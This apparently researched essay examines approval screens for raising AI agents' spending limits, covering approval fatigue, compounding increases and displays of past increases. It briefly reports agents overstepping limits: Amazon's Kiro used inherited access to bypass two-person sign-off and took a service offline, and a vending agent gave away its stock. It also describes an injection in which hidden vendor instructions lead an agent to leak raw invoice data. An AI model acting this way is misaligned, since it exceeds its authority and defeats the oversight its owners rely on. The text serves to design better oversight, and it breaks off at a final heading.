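# Approval screens for AI agents' limit increases: showing past increases and slowing approval

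## What a request to raise an agent's limit is, and how approval can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works towards a goal over many steps. The model picks an action based on the state of the task, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to pick the next one. People use agents to write code, answer support tickets, rent servers and buy things. Each step uses resources, so the people who run an agent usually set a limit on how much it may use, such as a number of dollars per month or processor hours. When the work needs more than the limit allows, a human has to decide whether to raise it. A limit request is a request for such an increase, and the approver is the person who grants or refuses it.

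Requiring approval is meant to ensure that an agent's consumption grows only when a person decides it should. This can fail if approvers see so many requests that they stop checking them carefully, or if small increases, each harmless on its own, compound into a large one that nobody chose.

### How software holds an agent to its limit

An agent's basic expense is its model. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word, for both what the agent sends to the model and what the model returns. A moderately active agent uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens a month, which cost roughly $3 to $15, according to Paperclip's *Costs*, the spending guide of a platform for running teams of agents. But a faulty loop can run up a four-figure bill in a weekend, Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it* warns. Tools add charges for the outside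 service and for the tokens the model needs to read the results. Memory costs compound because providers charge again at each step for everything the agent keeps in context. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes both effects. An agent doing technical work may also use processors and storage, which cloud companies limit by quota.

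Instructing an agent to spend no more than $50 would be a weak limit, because the model might not follow the instruction. AWS advises companies to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop, where prompts can't bypass them, and to check the budget before each model call.

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) works through such a check with invented prices. An agent answering a support ticket has a budget of two cents. The controller, a piece of ordinary code between the agent and the model, counts 1,200 tokens of input, allows for at most 250 tokens of output, and applies the dearest rates possible, $8 and $20 per million:

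(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

The controller sets that sum aside and lets the call go ahead. The reply costs $0.01, so the unused part returns to the budget, which now holds $0.01. A second reply could again cost $0.0146, which is more than the budget holds, so the controller does not send the second request.

Other systems check spending only after a run finishes. In an example from Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, a research agent with a $50 monthly cap has spent $47. A $6 run then brings the total to $53, and Paperclip pauses the agent. An agent can therefore slightly exceed this kind of limit, by up to the cost of whatever was running at the time.

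### One request, from filing to decision

When Paperclip pauses an agent, it cancels the agent's queued and running work, blocks new work and leaves its tasks assigned. It also opens a request for a budget override without anyone having to write one, as Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* explains. A card showing the agent's name, cap and actual spending then appears on the page where the company's human overseers manage costs. They can keep the agent paused or enter a higher cap and resume its work.

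The agent cannot raise its own cap. An approver can set a new one, which must exceed the $53 the agent has already spent. Entering $60 raises the cap by 20 percent, and the agent resumes work at once. If the approver leaves the agent paused, it resumes on the first of the next month under the old cap.

The card shows everything the approver needs to judge whether $60 would get this agent working again, but not whether the cap was $50 or $10 in the spring. Paperclip logs each decision in an audit trail, but the approver would have to go and read it.

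### Two existing request screens

Companies that buy AI for their staff face much the same decision when an employee runs out of allowance. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes the request an administrator receives after an employee clicks a button to ask for more usage. The request includes the employee's name and email address, the time it was made, the current limit, the level at which the company set that limit (such as personal, group or company-wide) and the spending so far in the period. In the guide's sample request, the employee has spent $489 of a $500 monthly limit.

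The request does not include an amount or a reason. The administrator sets the new limit, which is $750 in the guide's sample approval. An employee can have only one request pending, and a refusal hides the request button for 30 days, although the administrator can still raise the limit at any time. The request has no field for past increases. An administrator can look up an employee's earlier approvals separately, but a new personal limit overwrites the old one, and the summary of limit and spending goes blank once someone approves or refuses the request.

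nOps, whose software tracks what companies spend on AI, expects more of the requester. Its form displays the current limit, takes a desired new limit and has a box for the reason. nOps also works out a figure that would cover the person's projected spending for the period, and one click on "Use suggested" enters it. The reviewer sees the current and requested limits, the reason and the person's real usage, including which models they used, and can change the amount before approving it.

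The suggested limit saves people from working out a figure, which is worrying because neither the requester nor the approver then has to judge how much would be enough. The suggestion follows projected spending, so heavier use raises it. In nOps's list of people who have run out of allowance, the software supplies both a proposed limit and a generated explanation of the change. A reviewer can open a request straight from that list, and nOps marks it as automatically triggered. Since the software has already produced the amount and the reason, people only have to click once to open the request and once to approve it.

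The queue described in OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* similarly shows current usage and limit, a recommended limit that the approver can edit, a written justification, and a choice between a temporary and a permanent increase. Neither nOps nor OpenAI lists earlier increases among the things the approver sees.

### Requests that agents file themselves

On the Anthropic, nOps and OpenAI screens, people file the requests for their own use of AI. An employee may well spend the allowance on agents, but the employee, not the agent, files the request.

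In some products, the agent itself requests the increase. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* describes a connection that lets an agent view and adjust a customer's quotas. In one example, a person tells an agent to request an increase to 16 in the quota for a type of Nvidia graphics processor. The agent fills in the fields prescribed by Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, which are the preferred value, a justification and a contact email address. Google Cloud, the seller, then decides whether to approve the request. Its approval means that it is willing to supply 16 processors, not that the agent's owner, on reflection, wants the agent to have them. The field recording a request's origin has values for the web console and automatic adjustment, but none for an agent. Google Cloud does recommend giving agents a separate identity, which would let an owner identify their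 requests.

The closest match to an agent asking its own human for a higher limit is a tool from AgentPMT, a marketplace for agents. According to PolicyLayer's *AgentPMT-Send-Human-Request*, an entry in the security company's catalogue, an agent can use the tool to ask its human to enable a tool or workflow or to add funds to its budget. PolicyLayer, which sells controls on such tools, points out that an agent could call it repeatedly. Another entry in the catalogue, *request_limit_increase*, covers a tool that lets an agent ask the vendor Dock to raise a plan limit.

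Some requests that agents file look like requests to raise a limit but aren't. A spend request in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* covers one purchase from one seller and creates no standing limit. In a digital wallet from the company Cobo, the agent proposes a "pact" with its own budget and the conditions under which its authority ends, and the owner can approve, reject or adjust it. Until a person pairs the wallet with Cobo's app, however, the agent counts as the owner and its pacts take effect automatically, according to Cobo's *Review and approve pacts*. On Paperclip, an agent can propose to hire another agent with a monthly budget, as Paperclip's *Approvals* describes. Approving the hire can increase the team's spending without changing any existing agent's limit.

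Not every agent requests approval when it should. Paperclip's rule that an agent must seek approval before certain purchases is part of the agent's instructions, and Paperclip acknowledges that a model can fail to follow it. It therefore recommends a hard cap as well.

### Approval fatigue and ratcheting

Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's scrutiny as requests accumulate. It makes individual decisions worse. An approver may grant a request that they would have questioned or refused if it had arrived alone, first thing in the morning. An approval rate close to 100 percent is only weak evidence of fatigue, since the requests may all have been good.

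Ratcheting is the growth of a limit through many small increases that are rarely reversed. It needs no lapse of attention. Take an agent with a limit of $1,000 a month and an approver who raises it by 20 percent at each request. The $1,000 is the original baseline, the limit at the start, before any increase. After n approvals the limit in dollars is

1,000 × 1.2^n

and the cumulative multiple, the current limit divided by the original baseline, is 1.2^n.

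| Approvals | Monthly limit | Added by the latest approval | Cumulative multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | $1,200 | $200 | 1.2 |
| 4 | $2,074 | $346 | 2.1 |
| 8 | $4,300 | $717 | 4.3 |
| 12 | $8,916 | $1,486 | 8.9 |

Someone who simply adds up twelve 20 percent increases to a $1,000 limit gets a total increase of 240 percent, or a limit of $3,400. Because each increase compounds, the limit is actually about $8,900. The tenth increase adds $1,032, more than the original limit.

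Each of those approvals can be sensible. The agent does useful work, it has nearly reached its limit, and 20 percent more will keep it going. But the approver compares each increase with the current limit, which the previous approval has already raised. Suppose the agent has used 98 percent of its limit whenever a request arrives, about the proportion in Anthropic's sample. The screen shows $980 of $1,000 at the first request and $7,281 of $7,430 at the twelfth, which is the same proportion. A careful approver could say yes all twelve times without ever deciding whether the agent should have nearly nine times its original limit, which might be justified if its work has grown ninefold.

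Limits also mostly move up, because someone notices when a low limit stops an agent, but nobody has a reason to request a decrease when an agent keeps running under a limit that is too high. Software can add to this imbalance. Google Cloud lists two safety checks for quota changes, and both apply to decreases: one when the new quota would be below current usage, the other when the cut would exceed 10 percent. These checks reasonably protect running services, and increases need Google's approval anyway. But reversing a 20 percent increase requires a 16.7 percent cut, which triggers the second check unless the requester overrides it.

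Ratcheting and fatigue can occur separately. A tired approver may approve a single jump from $1,000 to $9,000 without examining it, and an alert approver may still approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. Ratcheting depends on how many increases one agent receives, while fatigue depends on how many requests one approver receives. One request a month won't tire an approver, but monthly increases of 20 percent raise a $1,000 limit to $8,916 within a year. An approver responsible for fifty such agents receives 600 requests a year, or more than two per working day.

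### Six devices

Three design features mainly counter ratcheting. A display of past increases shows the approver the original limit and the cumulative multiple, so that the twelfth request appears as a move from 7.4 to 8.9 times the starting limit. A waiting period, or cooldown, is a minimum wait between increases, or between a request and its taking effect. It slows the climb, and expiry, the automatic return of a raised limit to its earlier level after a set time, can reverse it. A hard ceiling is the highest limit the ordinary approver can set, however many requests they approve, and a related control, the step limit, is the most that one approval can add.

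The other three act mainly against fatigue. A request cap limits how many requests to raise a limit can reach an approver in a given period, which leaves more time for each. Batching means collecting several requests and deciding them together, so the approver is interrupted less often. Requiring a written reason from the approver is a form of friction, which is time or effort that a design deliberately adds to granting a request. It is meant to make it harder to approve without thinking. Cooldowns, request caps and hard ceilings still work when the approver has stopped reading, but a display of past increases does not help an approver who ignores it, and an approver can give a written reason as brief as "ok".

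## Evidence that approvers stop looking, and that small increases slip past them

Anthropic has measured how well people check an AI agent's requests, although these were requests to run commands, not to raise limits. In manual mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user a permission prompt and waits for a yes or no before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what happened when one of those prompts was plainly dangerous.

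### The swapped command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

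Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The commands were recognisable as dangerous, since the automated reviewer that Anthropic proposes as a replacement for the prompts blocked 937 of them.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. That drop is approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. If a design kept every approver as fresh as those testers, most of the dangerous commands would still get through. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work, or they may never have thought of checking commands as part of the job.

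The size of the fall is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one swapped command, so the 17 percent and the 5 percent come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the late group, or whether the timing of the command was randomized. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts, some of the difference comes from who was in each group rather than from fatigue. Testing each person twice would have caused a different problem, because a tester who notices one dangerous command will probably watch for another.

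Real users might do better or worse than the testers, who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for human review, because the same post announces that its automated reviewer will become the default. These caveats don't make it likely that most users check carefully. Even if the true catch rate were twice as high, people would still approve nearly three in four dangerous commands.

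### What users do with ordinary prompts

In everyday use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users click through permission prompts by reflex and look harder at plans.

That may be right, but the two percentages can't be compared directly as measures of attention. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user might also approve 97 percent of them. A plan gives a user more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may just be asking for a different plan. To compare attention in the two cases, one would need to know how many of each should have been refused.

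Late in a session, testers in the experiment refused about 5 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Users refuse about 3 percent of ordinary ones. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, then by that point the danger of a command hardly affected their answer. This is a guess, because Anthropic does not give the testers' refusal rate for ordinary prompts. A study of approval needs a refusal rate for harmless requests, since someone who refuses everything catches every dangerous command but is no use as an approver.

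Many users have stopped answering some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are broad. About 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python to run whatever code they are given, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

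Approvers of limit requests can avoid them in a similar way. Someone tired of raising an agent's limit from $1,000 to $1,200, and then to $1,440, can set it to $10,000 and get no more requests for a long time. It is not known whether approvers often do this, but the settings data suggest that they are tempted to. If they do, frequent requests can cause large increases as well as careless approval of small ones.

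Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This gap is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different work. It still indicates that the failure extends beyond testers with nothing at stake.

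### How far a command resembles a limit request

Both kinds of request interrupt someone who probably wants the work to continue. Most of the requests are reasonable, and they look much alike. Refusing one causes problems immediately, while any harm from a bad approval comes later. For these reasons, one would expect people to stop reading them.

The comparison is weakest on frequency. Claude Code can ask a developer dozens or hundreds of questions a day. An approver responsible for fifty agents that each file one limit request a month would take a month to see fifty prompts, the point after which the testers were catching 5 percent. A night's sleep may restore the attention that fifty prompts in a row wear away, and the experiment did not measure how people do with two requests a day. It is better evidence about an approver who clears a month's requests in one sitting or supervises hundreds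 of agents.

However, a long run of success can dull attention even without a stream of requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of failures between people and AI agents, describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On the trip that ended in the driver's fatal crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. A single crash can't show how common such habits are, but an approver whose last forty increases all turned out well is in a somewhat similar position, even if they were spread over a year.

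Another difference is that the swapped command was dangerous in itself, and a tester who read it could have seen that. A request to go from $7,430 to $8,916 looks fine on its face. Whether to grant it depends on what the agent has achieved, what it will do with the money and where its limit began, so an approver may not be able to judge the increase even after reading the request with full attention. In this respect, the experiment probably overstates how well approvers would judge limit requests.

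### The jar of pennies

The problem discussed so far is inattention, which would affect large and small requests alike. Another claim is that people accept a change more readily in small steps than all at once. If that is true, an approver who sees all the relevant facts might still let a limit rise gradually to a level they would have refused as a single increase.

Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran the classic experiment on this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They were interested in auditors and other watchdogs who tolerate growing dishonesty. They proposed that people judge each new act against those they have already accepted, so a slightly worse act seems acceptable if the previous one did.

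In the first study, 76 people, most of them students, saw pictures of a jar of pennies on a computer screen, each with an estimate of the money inside, and accepted or rejected each estimate. To accept one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it to be within 10 percent of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

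The gradual group first saw an estimate outside the 10 percent margin in round 4, when the screen showed $11.21 for a jar containing $10.01. Nothing indicated that the estimate had crossed the margin, and it was 37 cents higher than the previous one, an increase much like all the others.

Participants had a reason to be lenient. Accepting an estimate earned them 4 percent of it, and rejecting it earned nothing. The computer checked one decision in ten and charged $5 for accepting an estimate that was off by more than 10 percent. Accepting $14 earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so someone who knew the estimate was false could still expect to gain 6 cents by accepting it. This incentive applied equally to both groups and can't explain a difference between them, but it means that an acceptance was not always an honest mistake.

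Over rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group reportedly accepted 52 percent of the estimates, compared with 24 percent for the abrupt group.

| Round | Accepted after a gradual rise | Accepted after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |

Even taken at face value, these figures don't fully fit the idea. In the gradual group, acceptance more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, although the estimate hardly changed. If people were comparing each estimate with the last, round 11 should have looked like another 40-cent step. Acceptance also rose in the abrupt group, from 3 percent when $14 first appeared to 37 percent five rounds later, so a sudden jump may also come to seem normal if it stays in place.

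A second study, with 74 people, tested whether participants had come to believe the inflated figures. After twelve rounds of accepting and rejecting, they made their own estimates for four rounds and were paid only when these were within 10 percent of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The gradual rise had apparently shifted people's judgement by about a dollar, but their average estimate was still far below the $14 that 59 percent of that group had accepted in round 12. Many of them must have accepted a figure that they would not have given themselves, which looks more like tolerating the inflation than failing to notice it.

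### What became of the finding

Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, describing having "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer standing by them. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and cannot reproduce the published results.

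The research network FORRT keeps a register of replications, and its list for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* also records one failed replication of the paper and no successful one. The register does not identify the attempt, which may be the one that Bazerman joined rather than a second failure.

Research on whether small steps lead people into their own misconduct has mixed results. In four experiments by Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated more readily when the misdeeds were small and easy to excuse. The researchers argued that dishonesty therefore grows more easily by degrees. *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017) reports the opposite result from four other experiments. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they faced the option directly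 than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so money does not explain the difference.

Both sets of experiments study people's own cheating, not their approval of someone else's requests. Someone who cheats a little may want either to excuse it or to stop, whereas an approver who raises an agent's limit has done nothing shameful. The evidence on cheating might still be worth applying to approvers if it were consistent, but it conflicts, so it gives no reason to revive the claim about them.

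The jar task paid people for saying yes and kept the true amount in plain sight, so the failed replication leaves open whether people are equally alert to gradual and sudden change in other settings. But anyone who justifies a control on the ground that people are especially blind to small steps needs evidence for that, and the best-known evidence has lost the support of one of its two authors.

### Looking for ratcheting in recorded incidents

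If limits often ratchet upwards in practice, public records of AI failures might include examples. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve types of failure, counting some incidents under more than one. They placed 44 incidents (6.3 percent) under "overextension of delegated authority", which they define as permissions or decisions granted for one purpose that gradually extend into broader activities. In 28 of the 44, the AI system was working with a high degree of autonomy.

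The cases they describe are not examples of ratcheting, although the description sounds like it. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Apple paid $95 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that its assistant Siri recorded conversations that users had not meant it to hear. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

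None of these incidents involved ratcheting, in which a person grants new permissions one small increase at a time. The Copilot and Siri cases concerned how long or how widely an existing permission applied, and in the Kiro case an agent inherited a permission that nobody had meant it to have. The incidents support making permissions expire, and giving agents an identity separate from their owner's, more than they support showing approvers the history of past increases.

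A closer parallel, covered under another heading, involved an AI approver. For three weeks, an agent based on Claude ran a small vending business in an office with the goal of making a profit. Customers repeatedly talked it into concessions, until it had cut prices to zero, given away stock and bought a live fish. Together, these concessions left the business broke. This is only one case, though, and it shows little about how a human would respond to requests for a higher limit.

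The lack of clear cases of ratcheting is also little reassurance. The databases contain failures that became public, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts do not indicate how common each type of failure is. If a limit grows ninefold without causing an outage, the company may simply pay the bill, and the case is unlikely to make the news.

### Ratcheting without blindness

Ratcheting does not depend on any of this psychology. An approver who never tires and investigates every increase above 20 percent would look into a single request to go from $1,000 to $8,916, but not into twelve successive increases of 20 percent that lead to the same limit.

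Smaller steps only make the climb longer. If each approval multiplies the limit by 1 + r, then the number of approvals needed to reach a cumulative multiple M is the first whole number at or above

ln M / ln(1 + r)

Raising a limit tenfold takes 13 approvals if each increase is 20 percent, 25 if each is 10 percent, and 48 if each is 5 percent. An approver who insists on small increases will therefore see more requests for the same growth, and more requests cause fatigue.

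One could object that more requests also mean more chances to notice. Suppose that an approver has a 13.6 percent chance of catching any bad request, as the testers did. A single jump to nine times the original limit would get one such chance. Twelve steps would get twelve, and if these were independent, the probability of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.864^12 ≈ 0.83

Each 20 percent step looks less alarming than the ninefold jump, and someone who approved last month's increase will probably see this month's the same way. The objection that the gradual route is much riskier for an agent trying to get away with something would be sound if every step looked as alarming as the jump and each decision were independent.

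Suppose instead that the approver sees nothing unusual in any of the steps and refuses 3 percent of them more or less at random, as users of Claude Code do with commands. The chance that all twelve are approved the first time is 0.97^12, or about 69 percent. If the agent can ask again after a refusal, it will need 12.4 requests on average to get all twelve increases, so occasional refusals of this sort barely slow it down.

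The case against relying on bare approval therefore rests on Anthropic's measurement of a decline in scrutiny, at least for commands, and on the fact that small increases can compound into a large one. A special blindness to gradual change would make matters worse, but the evidence for it is poor and the argument doesn't need it. Participants in the jar experiment could see the pennies in every round, so to go wrong they had to misjudge or ignore what was in front of them. An approver looking at $7,281 of $7,430 can't see the original $1,000 on the screen. A designer can add the missing figure without first settling how people perceive slow change.

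## Showing the approver the history of past increases

A plain request screen shows the twelfth request in the running example as "+20%", from $7,430 to $8,916. If the software stores the original $1,000 limit, it only has to divide the requested limit by that number to show that the request would raise the limit to 8.9 times the original.

Published guidance on approval screens tends to leave out the history of past increases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, a coloured indicator of how hard it would be to undo, a panel with the agent's reasons, buttons to approve, reject or modify, and a clear statement of what happens if nobody answers. It does not list earlier approvals. The coloured indicator could also mislead someone approving a limit increase. Every increase would show green because a limit is easy to lower again, but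 lowering it does not bring back money the agent has already spent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval mechanisms from 5 academic papers, 15 production systems and 4 plugins on six dimensions. One dimension is how much the person sees about the action, but none covers what that person has already granted.

### The display, field by field

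Suppose a company set the $1,000 limit in November 2025 and has raised it by 20 percent every month since. When the twelfth request arrives on 24 November 2026, the full display would contain the following (the approvers' names are invented).

| Field | Twelfth request |
|---|---|
| Original baseline | $1,000 a month, set November 2025 |
| Current limit | $7,430 a month |
| Requested limit | $8,916 a month (+20%) |
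| Cumulative multiple | 7.4 now, 8.9 if approved |
| Past increases | 11, monthly from December 2025 to October 2026 |
| Approved by | Ortiz (9), Lindqvist (2) |
| Use of current limit | $7,281 (98%), with six days of the month left |
| If the pace continues | about $79,500 a month by November 2027 |

The multiple is easier to read than a percentage, because "+792%" and "892% of the original" describe the same limit and people confuse them. The multiple can't be calculated when the original baseline is zero or the new limit is "unlimited", so the screen has to show plain amounts in those cases.

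The projection assumes compound growth. If a limit has grown from B to L over t months, the same rate for another h months takes it to

L × (L / B)^(h/t)

With L at $8,916, B at $1,000 and both periods at twelve months, the formula gives about $79,500. If the limit instead rose by the same dollar amount each year, it would reach only $16,832, so the screen should state which assumption it uses. The formula is also unreliable early on. For example, if the only increase so far is 20 percent after one week, it gives a more than 13,000-fold increase over the following year. It would be sensible to leave the field blank until there have been several increases over several months.

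An agent will have used close to 98 percent of its current limit at almost every request, so this figure is informative mainly when it is low. A request made at 40 percent use, for example, needs explaining. The approver would also want to know what the agent accomplished with the money. If it resolved 400 support tickets for $980 in its first month and 3,000 for $7,281 in its latest, the cost per ticket has hardly changed, and a limit 8.9 times the original may be reasonable. Where a company can count an agent's output, the approval screen should show that count beside the multiple.

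Most of these fields require a record of every change to the limit, not just a record of requests. Anthropic overwrites the old limit with the new one. Its stored record of an employee's request includes the date of the decision and who made it, but not the approved amount. To calculate a cumulative multiple, a company would have to save each new limit as it took effect.

### Which starting point to measure from

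The US Department of Defense has had the same trouble with the cost of weapons. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, it must tell Congress when a large programme's cost per unit grows too far beyond the estimate in its approved plan, known as the baseline. The law used to require a notice at 15 percent growth and a formal certification at 25 percent, both measured from the latest approved baseline. But when a programme's goals became unachievable, the department could approve a new baseline and measure growth from that instead.

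Congress's audit office looked at what this did to the figures. As GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) put it, a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". The F/A-22 fighter had gone through 14 of them. These are some of the changes in unit cost, after inflation, that the office set side by side:

| Programme | Since latest baseline (reported) | Since original baseline (not reported) |
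|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4.1% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |
| Medium tactical trucks | −4.7% in 7 months | +155% in 177 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6.0% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |

In its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2006, Congress added the original baseline as a second basis for measuring breaches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress did this to stop the department from avoiding a breach simply by approving a new baseline. A "significant" breach now occurs at 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original, and a "critical" one at 25 or 50 percent. The change moved 11 programmes that had not been in breach into the significant category.

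The same arithmetic applies to agents. Repeated increases of 10 percent, each measured from the current limit, never reach the 15 percent line. Measured from the original baseline, the limit is up 33 percent after the third approval, which would cross the 30 percent line, and 61 percent after the fifth, which would cross the 50 percent line. The current limit is still worth showing on the screen. An agent at 8.9 times its original limit has already crossed every line drawn from the original baseline, so the approver has to compare a request with the current limit to tell another 20 percent increase from a sudden doubling.

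GAO also recommended a third comparison, with the previous year's budget request. For example, the cost of the Stryker armoured vehicle had risen 1.3 percent in the two months since its latest baseline, but 21 percent over twelve months. For an agent that has run for three years, last year's limit may be a better guide to current growth than its original limit.

An original baseline of $1,000 also stops being a useful comparison if a company moves the agent from answering tickets to running simulations. Under the US rules, the department can revise an original baseline only after a critical breach. A company could similarly restrict resets by allowing only someone senior to the ordinary approver to make them, and keep the old baseline in the log. It would also have to watch for unrecognised resets. If it retires the agent and deploys a successor with a starting limit of $8,916, the multiple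 drops to 1.0. Splitting the job between two new agents has the same effect, so it is safer to attach the baseline to the job than to the agent.

The choice of unit can also hide an increase. The F/A-18E/F's unit cost looked almost flat in ordinary dollars, at $94.6 million and then $94.9 million, but had risen 37 percent in constant dollars. Price changes can cause a similar problem with agents' limits. If a model provider halves its prices, an unchanged limit of $1,000 buys twice as many tokens, but a multiple calculated in dollars stays at 1.0.

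It is unclear how much the second yardstick restrained costs. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year in the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year in the thirteen years from 1997. But the service's older report noted that few analysts credited the act for slower cost growth, and tighter budgets and better estimates may explain much of it. Managers also learned to work around the thresholds. One helicopter programme reportedly cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Officials have also complained for decades that programmes begin with unrealistically low estimates, which makes later growth almost inevitable. Setting an agent's starting limit too low would inflate its cumulative multiple in the same way. If every agent in a company is at six times its original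 limit for this reason, approvers will soon learn to ignore the figure.

### An experiment with assembled history

Nobody appears to have tested such a display on limit requests. The closest experiment concerns another kind of request that looks harmless unless the approver knows what came before it. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Sending it would break the user's restriction, even though the user allows the tool, has approved the recipient, and would find the file's name ordinary.

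In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave such requests to 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty volunteers used each of four screens. Each volunteer made twelve decisions after two practice rounds, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

The plain prompt showed only a short description of the action. Another version added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order. The last screen, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but put them together, with the restriction quoted at the top and the relevant events highlighted. Directly above the buttons, a summary of the combined effect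 said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent proposed to send it to the auditor, without labeling this a violation.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
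| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Composed statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 when the same facts were presented as a composed statement. The 8.3-point difference is uncertain. After adjustment for task, workflow length and trial order, it was −7.9 points (95 percent interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the statement may have been no better than the log, or even slightly worse. The log differed from the screen before it in both the quoted restriction and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

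The composed statement saved about five seconds on the median decision compared with the log, with an interval that just excludes zero. Confidence also tracked accuracy somewhat better with the statement. The statement did not help volunteers catch violations that ran through several intermediate steps, and they approved 7 of 30 on each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed for a long chain of files. A sequence of limit increases is also long, but a single ratio summarises it without losing the total.

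Compared with the plain prompt, the composed statement doubled the decision time and raised the workload score by more than half. The extra 17 seconds per decision would add up to less than three hours a year for an approver with 600 limit requests. The refusals of legitimate requests are a more serious problem. If only 10 limit requests in 1,000 deserved refusal and the approval rates in the table still held, switching from the plain prompt to the composed statement would stop about 3 more bad requests and block about 58 more good ones. That might be acceptable if the bad increases are large and a blocked agent can ask again, but it looks much worse than the results in the table. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who rarely meet a bad request get used to approving. Twelve decisions in twenty minutes are too few to measure the fatigue that Anthropic found after fifty prompts.

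The study tested data flows rather than budgets, and its volunteers could compare the file with an explicit prohibition. An agent's original baseline doesn't prohibit anything, so an approver who sees "8.9 times the original" learns how far the limit has moved but not whether that is too far. To get closer to the conditions of the experiment, whoever sets the first limit could also write down the level at which they would want to reconsider, say $3,000 a month, and the screen could quote that sentence on every later request.

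### Why the history must come from a log

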